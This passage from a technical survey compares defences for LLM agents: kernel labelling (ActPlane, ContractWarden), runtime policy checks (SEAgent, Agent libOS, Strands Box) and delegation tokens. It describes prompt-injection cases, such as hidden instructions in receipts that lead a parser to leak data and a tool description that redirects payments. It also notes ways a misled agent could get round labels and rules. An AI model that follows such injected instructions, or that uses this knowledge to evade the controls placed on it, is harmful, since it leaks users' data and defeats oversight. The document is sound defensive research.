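Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, tested this with an agent whose script wrote and then renamed a temporary file, which an unrelated monitoring program later read. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside agent applications, could not follow the data past the file. Agent-Warden followed it in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods, on both an x86 and an ARM machine. It slowed a test of short process and file operations by 0.2% to 3.5%. But the marks exist only in memory, so they disappear when the computer restarts and sometimes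 when memory runs short. The system also misses files that a program accesses by mapping them into its memory.

A mark like this connects an action to an agent, but not to a particular request. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) intercepts the agent's messages to its model before encryption and gives each new prompt its own label. In one test, an agent installed a scheduled job that later opened a connection for an attacker. The system's scheduler started the job, so the job did not descend from the agent's process, but AgentLoupe still traced the connection to the original prompt. Such a record would help Alice find out which of her requests led to a leak. AgentLoupe added at most 8% to the time of three coding tasks. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often it misses a link or creates a false one.

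### ActPlane: rules about what happened before

ActPlane, also built on eBPF, can block an action based on what the process has already done or read. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed its rule language after studying the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for coding agents. In 81% of the projects, at least one instruction depended on the order of events or the origin of data, such as running the tests before committing a change.

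A rule for Alice's receipts might look like this:

```
source RECEIPT = file "/home/alice/Receipts/**"

rule keep-receipts-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if RECEIPT
  unless target "192.0.2.25"
  because "You have read a receipt. Connect only to the mail server."
```

The first line defines a label and the files it comes from. The rule names the operation to control, the effect, an exception for the mail server's address, and a message for the agent. The effect can be "block", which refuses an operation before it happens, "kill", which ends the process just afterwards, or "notify", which only sends the message.

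Any process that reads a receipt acquires the label RECEIPT and passes the label to the processes it starts and the files it writes. Processes that read those files acquire the label too. ActPlane stores each set of labels as a row of bits, so it can combine two sets in a single operation.

An exception can also depend on the order of events. Alice could forbid the agent to start her mail program unless a checking program has finished successfully since the report last changed. This rule helps when an agent forgets a step, but it is weak against an attack, because a misled agent could write its own mail program under a different name. The rule about connections would still apply to that program.

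ActPlane groups processes into nested domains. A child domain inherits all its parent's rules and can add its own:

- policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

An agent can put its PDF parser under stricter rules while the parser is running. A checker in the kernel rejects any change that would weaken an inherited rule, including a new label designed to satisfy one of the rule's exceptions. This gives Alice the same guarantee about sub-agents as Landlock's layers do, but for rules that depend on earlier events. The agent cannot change rules loaded before it starts, regardless of who wrote them.

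### Explaining a refusal to the model

When a kernel refuses an operation, the program normally receives only an error code. An agent that doesn't know why it was refused may try the same thing another way. ActPlane returns the rule's message to the model.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of these messages with 38 rules and 190 recorded sequences of coding work. Of these sequences, 114 broke a rule, some directly and others by hiding the forbidden action in a script or an ordinary-looking file. An agent continued from each recording for up to five more steps, and a language model judged the outcome.

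| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 77.2% | 75.4% |
| Agent complied after detection | 97.7% | 31.4% |
| Wrong interventions in the 76 harmless sequences | 18 | 1 |

The messages made a large difference for an agent trying to follow the rules, but false alarms also rose. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. An agent following an attacker's instructions may use the message to look for a way around the rule, so Alice has to rely on the block itself to stop an attack.

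In a separate test, another model wrote rules for 361 office and personal tasks after reading only the task descriptions. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of the tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of these. In some of the other 28, the agent caused harm through a message, or through a service that the kernel hooks could not monitor. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

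### ContractWarden: three choices for each file

ContractWarden has a much simpler policy. Alice declares a list of files and folders, which Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, call assets. For each task, every asset gets one of three settings:

| Setting | Effect | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| allow | No added restriction | ~/Reports |
| deny | The task can't open, change, rename or delete it | ~/.ssh |
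| no_egress | The task can read it but loses network access afterwards | ~/Receipts |

A model may suggest the settings, but a person must confirm every one. The system depends on the person choosing well, although deciding how much authority a task needs is difficult.

For each process or file x, the kernel keeps a state S(x) = ⟨L(x), E(x)⟩. L is a row of up to 64 bits that shows which tasks have influenced x. E is 1 if x may not send anything out. When data could pass between two objects, the kernel joins their states:

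- ⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a bit in the result is 1 if it was 1 in either state. Joining two states can therefore only add restrictions. A new process takes on its parent's state, a file takes on the state of any process that opens it for writing, and a process takes on the state of any file it reads. Pipes and local sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, pass the state on too.

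Suppose a hidden instruction makes Alice's parser copy the receipts into a temporary file. A second program, which belongs to another task and has network access, then tries to upload that file. With L shortened to two bits, the states change as follows:

| Step | Parser | Temporary file | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs start | ⟨01, 0⟩ | | ⟨10, 0⟩ |
| Parser reads a receipt | ⟨01, 1⟩ | | ⟨10, 0⟩ |
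| Parser writes the temporary file | ⟨01, 1⟩ | ⟨01, 1⟩ | ⟨10, 0⟩ |
| Second program reads the file | ⟨01, 1⟩ | ⟨01, 1⟩ | ⟨11, 1⟩ |
| Second program tries to upload it | ⟨01, 1⟩ | ⟨01, 1⟩ | ⟨11, 1⟩: denied |

The upload fails even though the second program never opened a receipt. The second program's L now includes the parser's task, so the ban on reading ~/.ssh applies to that program too.

The second program might have connected to the attacker's server before it read the file. ContractWarden therefore checks network use when a program creates a socket, when it connects and each time it sends. ActPlane doesn't check when a program sends data, so a process could open a connection, then read a receipt and send it.

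### Holding the task until the rules are ready

If a monitor registers a process only after it has started, the process can act before any rules apply. ContractWarden prevents this with a gate:

1. A launcher creates the new process, which waits before running any of the agent's code.
2. The launcher obtains a pidfd, a handle for that exact process. An ordinary process number would be less safe, because Linux can later reuse it for a different process.
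3. It sends the handle and the confirmed settings to a privileged program.
4. That program checks them, installs the file rules, attaches the task's state to the process and reads it back to make sure it is there.
5. The launcher opens the gate, and the agent's code starts.

If any step fails, the process stays behind the gate. Sandlock similarly makes a program wait until its supervisor is ready.

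### What the tests showed

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 security properties, running each test 30 times. The tests covered transfers through files, pipes and sockets, sending over already open connections, failed installations and the reuse of process IDs. All 570 runs gave the expected result.

The tests show that the implemented checks work reliably, but the researchers chose the properties to fit their own design, and nobody was trying to break it. One of the 19 properties confirms that a rule for a folder reaches a new file 31 levels below it but not one 32 levels below. On the same list, a fixed version of ActPlane passed 9, partly met 4, failed 3, did not support 2 and behaved differently on 1. Each ActPlane test ran only once, and the list leaves out many of ActPlane's features, such as rules about the order of events.

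The two papers report very different slowdowns:

| Test | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of an agent's work, 32 rules | 1.9% | |
| Building the Linux kernel, 32 rules | 6.5% | |
| Building the Linux kernel, up to 100 rules | Up to 8.4% | |
| Repeated file access, virtual machine | 33–61% | 12–13% |
| Repeated file access, physical machine | 137–179% | 36–62% |

The first three rows come from Zheng and colleagues and the last two from Cui and colleagues. The replay contained 68 tool actions, and building a kernel takes a lot of computation, so file access took up only part of the time, but ContractWarden's tests did almost nothing except access files. In one test, a program opened, read and closed a file a million times. Each round took about 0.76 microseconds without ContractWarden and 1.02 with it, an increase of a third but only a quarter of a microsecond.

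Zheng and colleagues' own measurements of single operations under ActPlane agree with the higher figures. When no rule was triggered, opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane, 1.24 with one rule and 6.92 with 32, so even one rule more than doubled the time. But with 32 rules, opening 10,000 files would take only about 63 milliseconds longer than without ActPlane, while a model may need several seconds for one reply.

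ContractWarden was faster than ActPlane in the file tests, which ran the same code on the same machines for both. The percentages in the two papers can't be compared directly because the workloads, hardware and rules differed. Cui and colleagues have not yet tested ContractWarden with realistic agent work.

### Undeclared files and spreading labels

ContractWarden protects only the assets that someone has declared. If Alice's mail program keeps a second copy of each receipt in another folder, the agent can read that copy and upload it. An ActPlane rule that names only ~/Receipts does not cover that copy either.

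Labels can also spread too far. ContractWarden marks a file when a restricted process gains write access to it, even if none of the receipts' contents end up there. If the parser opens a shared log file for writing, programs that read the log afterwards could lose their network access. Similarly, if the parser asks a local name-lookup service for an address over a Unix socket, the service becomes restricted and may no longer be able to look up names for anyone.

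Less tracking would cause fewer failures but would also miss leaks. AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by starting a fresh one with each prompt and keeping only a link to the old one. That is reasonable for a log, but a system that blocks leaks can't drop a restriction just because Alice types a new prompt. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess without the inherited labels. A trusted program would have to control this, because a misled agent could otherwise escape a label by starting an unlabeled process and passing it the receipts.

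ActPlane and ContractWarden both change labels automatically, as Asbestos did. An attacker could therefore send data by choosing which helper programs lose their network access. Neither paper claims to stop such hidden signals.

### Getting the report out

ContractWarden has no ordinary way to release data. Alice's report inherits no_egress from the receipts, so the agent can't mail it. Changing the setting for ~/Receipts would not help, because processes and files keep restrictions already acquired. Even Alice's own mail program could lose network access by opening the report. Cui and colleagues recommend a separate, trusted release mechanism but have not built one.

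The agent might fail before it writes the report. ContractWarden can't make exceptions for particular destinations, so an agent runtime that reads a receipt, or only reads the parser's output through a pipe, also loses its connection to a remote model. To do Alice's job under ContractWarden, the agent would need a model on her own computer and another way to send the result.

ActPlane is more flexible. Its rules can permit chosen destinations, and a "declassify" statement can name a program allowed to remove a label. Alice could use this statement for a small mail program that accepts only totals and sends them to the accountant. When Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 instructions from real projects into rules, none of the rules used the statement, so there is little evidence of how well it works in practice.

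### Data inside the model's context

Suppose an agent reads Alice's receipts and photographs, then writes a caption for a picture. The caption file has to carry the labels of both folders, even if the caption uses nothing from the receipts, because the kernel can detect only that one process read both folders and wrote the file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating these flows as an open research problem, because a language model mixes everything it receives. Software inside the agent runtime can track individual values before they reach the model, but the kernel can track only processes, files and connections.

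Running the two jobs in separate processes would keep their labels apart if the processes shared no data, but this is harder to guarantee with a remote model. If Alice permits the connection, the receipts leave her computer, and the kernel can't track them on the provider's server. The provider's service might store the conversation and use it in a later session, and details from the receipts would then arrive over the network as unlabelled text. ActPlane could label everything that comes from the model's server, but then every agent process would carry that label from the model's first reply onward.

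## Access control inside the agent runtime

Alice wants her agent to send one message to one person. The kernel can't enforce this by itself, because by the time the message reaches it, the recipient's address is usually part of an encrypted stream to a mail server. The agent runtime handles the same action earlier, as a tool call with named arguments:

```
send_email(to = "accountant@example.com",
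           attachment = "~/Reports/summary.pdf")
```

A rule in the runtime can check the recipient's address and block anything not going to the accountant. It can also distinguish actions that look the same to the kernel, such as reading and deleting a calendar entry, which may both be web requests to the same server.

Ordinary code has to make this check, because a misled model could approve its own mistakes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user of a conventional operating system and the runtime to the kernel. Someone may trick a user into installing malware, but the system should still limit the damage.

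Fixed rules also make the worst case easier to calculate. Brooker (2026) gives the example of a refund agent. If code outside the model allows only one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the company can work out the most it could lose, whatever the model does.

### SEAgent: rules about a chain of calls

Reading a receipt and sending an email are both reasonable actions for Alice's agent, but the danger comes from doing one after the other. Several research systems, including Progent, check tool calls against fixed rules, which can refer to a call's arguments. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such systems check each call separately.

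SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves during a task. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow shows that one passed information to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules.

The rules refer to labels on each tool. These state whether the tool acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how serious its effects could be. Two more labels state whether its output is trustworthy and whether it is personal. A rule for Alice might be:

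```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND B.object=="EXTERNAL"
     AND !B.args.to.match("^accountant@example\.com$")
```

If tool A has returned personal data, the agent can't then use an external tool B unless the recipient is the accountant. The star stands for anything between A and B, including other agents, so the agent can't avoid the rule by asking a sub-agent to send the message.

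SEAgent calls this mandatory access control, but unlike SELinux it allows any call that no rule forbids. A missing rule or a wrong label can therefore let a harmful call through. For example, one of its standard rules blocks risky actions after the agent has read untrusted text through an external tool. Alice's receipts come from strangers, but a tool that reads them from her disk would probably count as local, so the rule wouldn't apply.

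Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They compared it with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, which assigns each tool to a separate model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with ranges covering different kinds of harm:

| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: instructions in a tool's result | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
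| InjecAgent: instructions in a reference database | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, overall | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

The researchers wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind, and people corrected the labels a model proposed. The zeros show that the rules work when the labels are right, but they are weaker evidence that the rules would stop an attacker who studies them to find a way around them.

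SEAgent could also make an agent less useful, so the researchers tested it on API-Bank, a set of 214 harmless tasks with 52 tools. When they gave the agent each task as a single request, it did better with SEAgent than without any defense on tasks with one tool or with three or more, and worse on tasks with two. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labeled "untrusted".

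SEAgent had more difficulty with longer conversations. It clears the agent's context after each request, and a separate model chooses which earlier messages to restore. With this memory switched on, accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50%, compared with 74% for the undefended agent. The average over all tasks fell from 73% to 68%.

A further test with several cooperating agents ran without the security rules because a model simulated the tools, so its good success rates don't measure how much the rules would interfere with tasks. Ji and colleagues offer a case study of an attack that passes through another agent. A search agent from an unknown developer asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocks the call because the chain began with an untrusted agent.

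### Tracking values instead of calls

CaMeL, another research system, is designed to keep hostile text from influencing the plan at all. One model plans the tool calls using only the user's request. A second, quarantined model processes outside text. A trusted interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from.

Hostile text can still supply a false value. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked the agent to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that gave a different ID, and the agent let the attacker in.

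The interpreter's record could support a rule against using IDs from messages. But the owner had asked the agent to use such an ID, so the rule would have blocked the real request too. Alice has the easier choice of typing the accountant's address herself instead of letting the agent find it in her documents.

Fides, a similar system, attaches secrecy and integrity labels to values and lets the planning model pass a value to a tool without reading it. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach in a modified version of Android, which replaces private data with placeholders such as "<home-address:uuid>" before the agent receives it and keeps the real values in a vault. When the agent needs to enter the address in a form, it asks a trusted component, which checks the policy, asks the user if necessary, and fills in the field.

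The vault can also compare or combine values and return another placeholder. Labels follow the data through these steps, and the system checks them again before any data leaves. This could keep a bank account number on one of Alice's receipts out of the model's context. The amounts are harder to keep out, because the agent would have to read them unless the vault could add them up.

In a test of 30 tasks in real applications, the same agent completed 76% of the work on AOHP and 54% on ordinary Android. On the tasks it finished on both systems, it used about half as many tokens on AOHP. These gains don't measure security, because AOHP also gives agents simpler interfaces and lets them work in the background. Zhao and colleagues examined AOHP's protection of private data in separate case studies.

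### Agent libOS: checks below the tools

Some agents can write new tools while they work. If a runtime checks permissions inside each tool, an agent could write one that omits the check. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) moves the checks down to the runtime's primitives, the basic operations that tools use to read files, start programs or send data. Zhang compares tools to the functions of the C library, which make system calls easier to use but don't decide whether the kernel will allow them.

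Agent libOS permits an operation r by an agent process p only if every part of this condition is true:

- allowed(p, r) = live(p) ∧ capability(p, r) ∧ ceiling(p, r) ∧ policy-or-approval(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

To perform an operation, an agent's process must be active and hold a capability for it. A capability can have an expiry date and a limited number of uses, and an agent can pass it on only with the same or narrower rights. The operation must also stay within the current task's ceiling, a limit that applies even if the agent holds broader capabilities from earlier work. Either a fixed policy or a person must approve the operation, but a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. Finally, the operation must fit the agent's budget and go through one of the checked primitives.

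Sending data requires a second check. Agent libOS labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and combined data gets the highest secrecy and lowest trustworthiness of its sources. The runtime also keeps a register, which the model can't change, of recipients and how much each may receive. If a recipient may receive sensitive data only with permission, the runtime can ask Alice to approve a one-time release.

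This comes very close to what Alice wants. The release covers one exact message, one recipient and one sending process, and it has a deadline. If the agent changes the report after she approves it, the release no longer applies. The report also keeps its label, so sending it again requires a new release. Alice still has to read the report before she approves it, since a misled agent could have put the wrong information in it.

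In Zhang's tests, the runtime completed all 33 tasks safely, and 119 checks for unauthorised effects and 119 for wrongful refusals found none. In a separate test with a real model, all 12 runs of a set of workflows were safe and successful. Zhang describes these as results for one configuration, not estimates of how often the system would fail in general use.

Agent libOS runs on top of an ordinary operating system and doesn't claim to be a kernel-grade sandbox. It confines agent-written code to a separate environment with a single way to call the runtime. But a local MCP server runs as native code under the host's account. The runtime can check a request to that server, but it has to trust what the server does next.

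### What the runtime misses

No runtime check can control the system calls that a program makes after its command is approved. If Alice's runtime approves "python3 summarise.py", for example, the script's own system calls do not pass through the runtime's checks. Pirch and colleagues note that many security proposals assumed agents would act almost entirely through MCP servers, where one set of checks could cover every call. Newer agents, however, increasingly use other tools directly.

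The case for runtime checks is that they cover different actions from operating-system checks:

| Action | Runtime | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the report to a stranger | Can refuse the recipient | Handles an ordinary connection to the mail server |
| A script opens ~/.ssh | Checked only the command that started the script | Can refuse access |
| A script connects to an unknown server | Checked only the command that started the script | Can refuse the connection |
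| The agent sends the accountant a false total | Handles a permitted call | Handles an ordinary connection to the mail server |

Neither layer detects the false total. Both layers can also fail together. If a script can read Alice's mail password and connect to the mail server, it can send mail to anyone without using the runtime's mail tool. To prevent this, the operating system would have to stop the script from reading the password or let only the runtime contact the mail server.

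### AgentBound: permissions for tool servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the operating system to confine MCP servers. These programs often run with all the user's permissions, even if they only look up the weather. AgentBound gives each server a manifest, a file listing the general kinds of access the server needs, much like an Android app's permissions. When the server starts, the user narrows these to specific permissions, such as reading one folder or contacting one website.

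AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container. The container includes only the approved folders and environment variables, and a firewall blocks all but the approved network addresses. The server's code doesn't need to change. Alice's mail server could be allowed to read ~/Reports and connect to her mail provider, but not to read her SSH keys. As with other network rules, this wouldn't restrict whom it could email.

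Most existing servers have no manifest, so the researchers had language models write them from the source code of 296 popular servers. About 83% needed network access, 80% needed to read environment variables and 74% needed to read files. To check the results, they sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and wrote 48 by hand for comparison.

Nearly three-quarters of the developers didn't reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% comes from the 21 who reached a decision, of whom 17 accepted the manifest and 4 rejected it. The handwritten manifests are better evidence. They agreed with the generated ones on 787 of 816 permissions (96%), and 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop a server from working properly but wouldn't give it too much access.

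In a test with four malicious servers from a public collection, AgentBound stopped two that tried to contact an attacker's address. It didn't stop an attack on a database that the server was allowed to use, or an attack in which a tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The payment went through a permitted tool to a permitted service, and only the recipient was wrong. A rule in the runtime could have checked the recipient.

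AgentBound added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start-up and less than a millisecond to an average operation. Its protection depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, so a flaw in either could let a server escape its container.

### Strands Box: one way out

Amazon's Strands Box connects the two layers more tightly. Seatbelt confines the agent so that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box", as Marc Brooker of AWS puts it. According to Help Net Security, that layer has four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for requests to MCP servers, and a network gateway.

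The two interpreters address the problem with summarise.py. Strands Box runs the script in its own Python interpreter, which can check what the script does as well as the command that started it. For services that Alice has set up, the agent receives only a placeholder for the access key, and the network gateway inserts the real key as the request leaves. A script that prints all its environment variables would reveal only placeholders for those keys.

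Each checkpoint consults a policy engine, which refuses any action that no rule permits. The rules use Dogwood, a language AWS wrote for agents. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood, unlike AWS's earlier policy language, Cedar, lets rules refer to what the agent has already done. Rules can also depend on how an earlier action turned out, according to AWS. One rule might let an agent publish code only after its tests have passed, and another might limit its payments to $100 a day. Alice could let her agent email the accountant only after a separate tool has checked the totals.

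ActPlane enforces similar rules in the kernel, but it can't read a payment's amount or an email's recipient. Strands Box can use such details because its checkpoints interpret the agent's commands and messages. Brooker acknowledges that the extra code in those checkpoints gives Strands Box a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the code on which its security depends. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively, but it still falls far short of Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

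*Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes another AWS project, which limits what scripts can do by having them written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to files or the network. A script can reach the computer only through operations that the system provides, and the system checks each operation against a policy. The disadvantage is that agents couldn't use their existing Python programs.

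A checkpoint that works perfectly will still enforce a badly written rule. Brooker concedes that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and unintended routes to a resource. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight can also show which of an agent's recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. Greenlight can send approved rules to Strands Box or to AWS's cloud gateway for agents.

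### Nine mechanisms in four runtimes

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues examined how far four popular open-source runtimes had adopted nine protections used in operating systems. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant with many features. IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot is deliberately small, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra restrictions.

| Mechanism | Finding |
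|---|---|
| Narrow interface to the computer | NemoClaw restricts file paths and hides credentials, but an add-on can still replace a trusted tool |
| Isolation between tasks | None of the four; tools share one model context |
| Sandboxing | NemoClaw confines the whole agent; IronClaw confines tools it calls directly, but not those behind MCP servers; Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default; OpenClaw has none by default |
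| Permissions for each tool | Limited; IronClaw has four broad permissions |
| Network filtering | NemoClaw filters the whole agent's traffic; IronClaw has a list of permitted addresses for tools |
| Safer programming languages | IronClaw's core is in Rust |
| Small trusted core | Nanobot's main loop has fewer than 6,000 lines |
| Protected logs | Most agents use simple log files that a malicious tool can overwrite |
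| Separation of data from instructions | No widely adopted solution |

The researchers tested several of these protections with 16 attacks. They ran each agent in a virtual machine, restored it to the same state before every attack, and used eBPF to record what the agent did. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the results show what each runtime permits, not how often a model would comply with an attack.

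Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw failed all five sandbox tests, IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed one, and Nanobot passed all five with its sandbox switched on. Small mistakes caused the remaining failures. For instance, an attacker could change IronClaw's settings even though its tools ran in a sandbox.

Isolation was much weaker, and in all four runtimes one person using a shared agent could obtain another person's data. A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't prevent this, because both people's conversations are inside it. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context containing only the data it needs.

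A small core or a safer language did not make the other protections unnecessary. Seven attacks succeeded against both Nanobot and IronClaw, although fewer applied to IronClaw because it lacks some of the features they target. Only NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary web pages, but all four runtimes let an attacker use the agent's chat account to write to strangers. None had a rule about who may receive a message, which Alice needs for her report.

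## Passing authority to sub-agents and remote services

Landlock can guarantee that Alice's PDF parser gets no more access than the agent that started it, but only if both run on the same kernel. If the parser runs on another company's machine, or an online service delivers the mail, Alice's kernel can't enforce any limits there. The remote service receives only a request over the network, so the request has to include evidence of what Alice allowed.

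If one policy system controls both an agent and its sub-agent, a simple record is enough to pass authority between them. *Delegation as Data* describes a demonstration in which an agent records what its sub-agent may do, in which folders, and until when. A policy engine then checks each of the sub-agent's actions against this record.

Separate companies don't share a policy engine, so they use tokens. Most online services accept bearer tokens, secret strings that work for anyone who presents them. An agent that passes such a token to a sub-agent gives it access to everything the token allows.

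### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or recover the key from the code.

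Suppose Alice keeps her receipts with an online storage service. Her agent uses a remote parser, which sends scanned pages to a text-recognition service. K is a key that only the storage service knows:

| Step | Text added | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Storage service issues the macaroon to Alice | id = 7341 | s₀ = HMAC(K, "id = 7341") |
| Alice passes it to the agent | folder = Receipts, until 20:00 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = Receipts, until 20:00") |
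| Agent passes it to the parser | operation = read | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read") |
| Parser passes it to text recognition | file = 0412.pdf | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "file = 0412.pdf") |

Each signature is the key for computing the next one. A macaroon contains all the text so far but only the latest signature, so the text-recognition service receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃. When the text-recognition service asks for the file, the storage service repeats the four calculations, starting from K, and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

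The text-recognition service can't gain access to the whole folder by deleting the last caveat, because it would then need s₂ as the signature, and it can't compute s₂ from s₃. It could add a caveat that allows every file, but the earlier caveat would still apply.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, Alice's mail token could require confirmation from an approval service on her phone. The confirmation is itself a macaroon and can expire within seconds.

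The chain of signatures is essential. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested a simpler design in which the agents shared one HMAC key. A valid code proved that a key holder had made it, but not that the authority still matched what the user had granted. Macaroons have a related weakness if several services need to check them, because checking a macaroon requires the original key, and anyone with that key can forge one (*AIP*, 2026).

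*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) adapts macaroons for agents. Each agent adds to the macaroon its name and the permissions it is passing on. Before a service acts, a central server checks that the user and every agent in the chain have the necessary permission.

Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for OAuth Token Exchange, a standard in which a central server issues a new token at every step. The difference matters little today, because a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average, and the language model accounted for about 10 of them. A malicious agent could enter the name of an agent with more privileges instead of its own, so Veski and colleagues suggest having a network proxy add the names or having each agent sign its own entry.

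### Signed delegation chains

An agent makes a public-key signature with its private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature but not to forge one. Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose delegation chains built from these signatures. The drafts are working documents, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and are not yet standards.

OAuth Token Exchange can already record who acts for whom, as Taos did, but it treats earlier links in the chain as information only. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in February 2026, that let a compromised intermediary submit tokens from two different delegations and receive a correctly signed token for a chain that never existed. In Sweeney's protocol, a delegation server signs a receipt naming both agents and both tokens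 at each step. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a verifiable record of the chain to ordinary OAuth tokens.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to arrange a rental car. The agent may read bookings, create them and authorise payments until 12:00. It hires another company's booking agent and passes on only the first two permissions, until 11:00. The rental service checks both delegations, because if it checked only the last one, an agent in the middle could have given itself more authority.

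Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, offers finer limits. A token can name a tool and restrict its arguments, so Alice's could allow send_email only with the accountant's address. The main differences between the three designs are:

| | Niyikiza | Hassan | Sweeney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the authority | The agent, offline | The agent | The delegation server |
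| What the limits cover | Tools and their arguments | Permissions, kinds of action, number of changes | Operations, resources, number of calls |
| Maximum length of the chain | Set in the token | Set by the receiving service | Five steps recommended |

Sweeney's server has to be available at every step, but it can cancel a token quickly. Niyikiza's agents can work without contacting the issuer.

Narrowing a token restricts the receiver but not the agent that narrowed it. If a receipt misleads Alice's main agent, the parser's narrow token doesn't help, because the main agent still has the broader one. Hassan acknowledges this problem and offers no solution. Replying to Niyikiza on a mailing list, Neil (2026) noted that a macaroon's receiver never gets the parent's signature, but in Niyikiza's design the parent tokens stay valid and travel with the chain. Neil asked what would stop the last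 agent from sending a parent token back to an earlier agent.

### Bounded Agents

To stop harmful combinations of permitted actions, as SEAgent does, Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, keeps a record of what all the agents in a session have done. Each agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). When an agent delegates, software outside the model combines its scope with the limits of the sub-agent's role:

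- (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Delegation can therefore remove permissions or add prohibitions, but never the reverse. A sub-agent also inherits its parent's budget, minus what the parent has already spent, so delegating doesn't reset it.

Muruaga tested the system on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent attacks. For AgentDojo, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether a model would fall for the attack. For InjecAgent, Muruaga checked only whether the rules would block the attacker's call. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

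| Attack | No defence | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Most direct-harm attacks succeeded because they needed only one permitted action, whose arguments the system doesn't check in detail. The 0% results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker can also read the data in one session and send it in another.

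Agents completed the user's task 13.9 percentage points less often under the strict rules, across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve actions that needed permission.

Alice's job is hard for this design to handle because it requires reading private files and then sending mail, a combination the rules would normally forbid. The system lets her declare in advance that the task needs both. But that exception lifts the ban, so another mechanism would have to check the recipient.

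### Stand-in credentials

Stand-in credentials, such as the placeholders in Strands Box, let an agent use a key that only a proxy outside the sandbox can read. In Sweeney's version, a request takes four steps:

1. The agent sends the proxy its request and its delegation token, which contains a reference to the key but not the key itself. It also proves that it has the private key that belongs with the token.
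2. The proxy checks that the token is valid and allows this operation.
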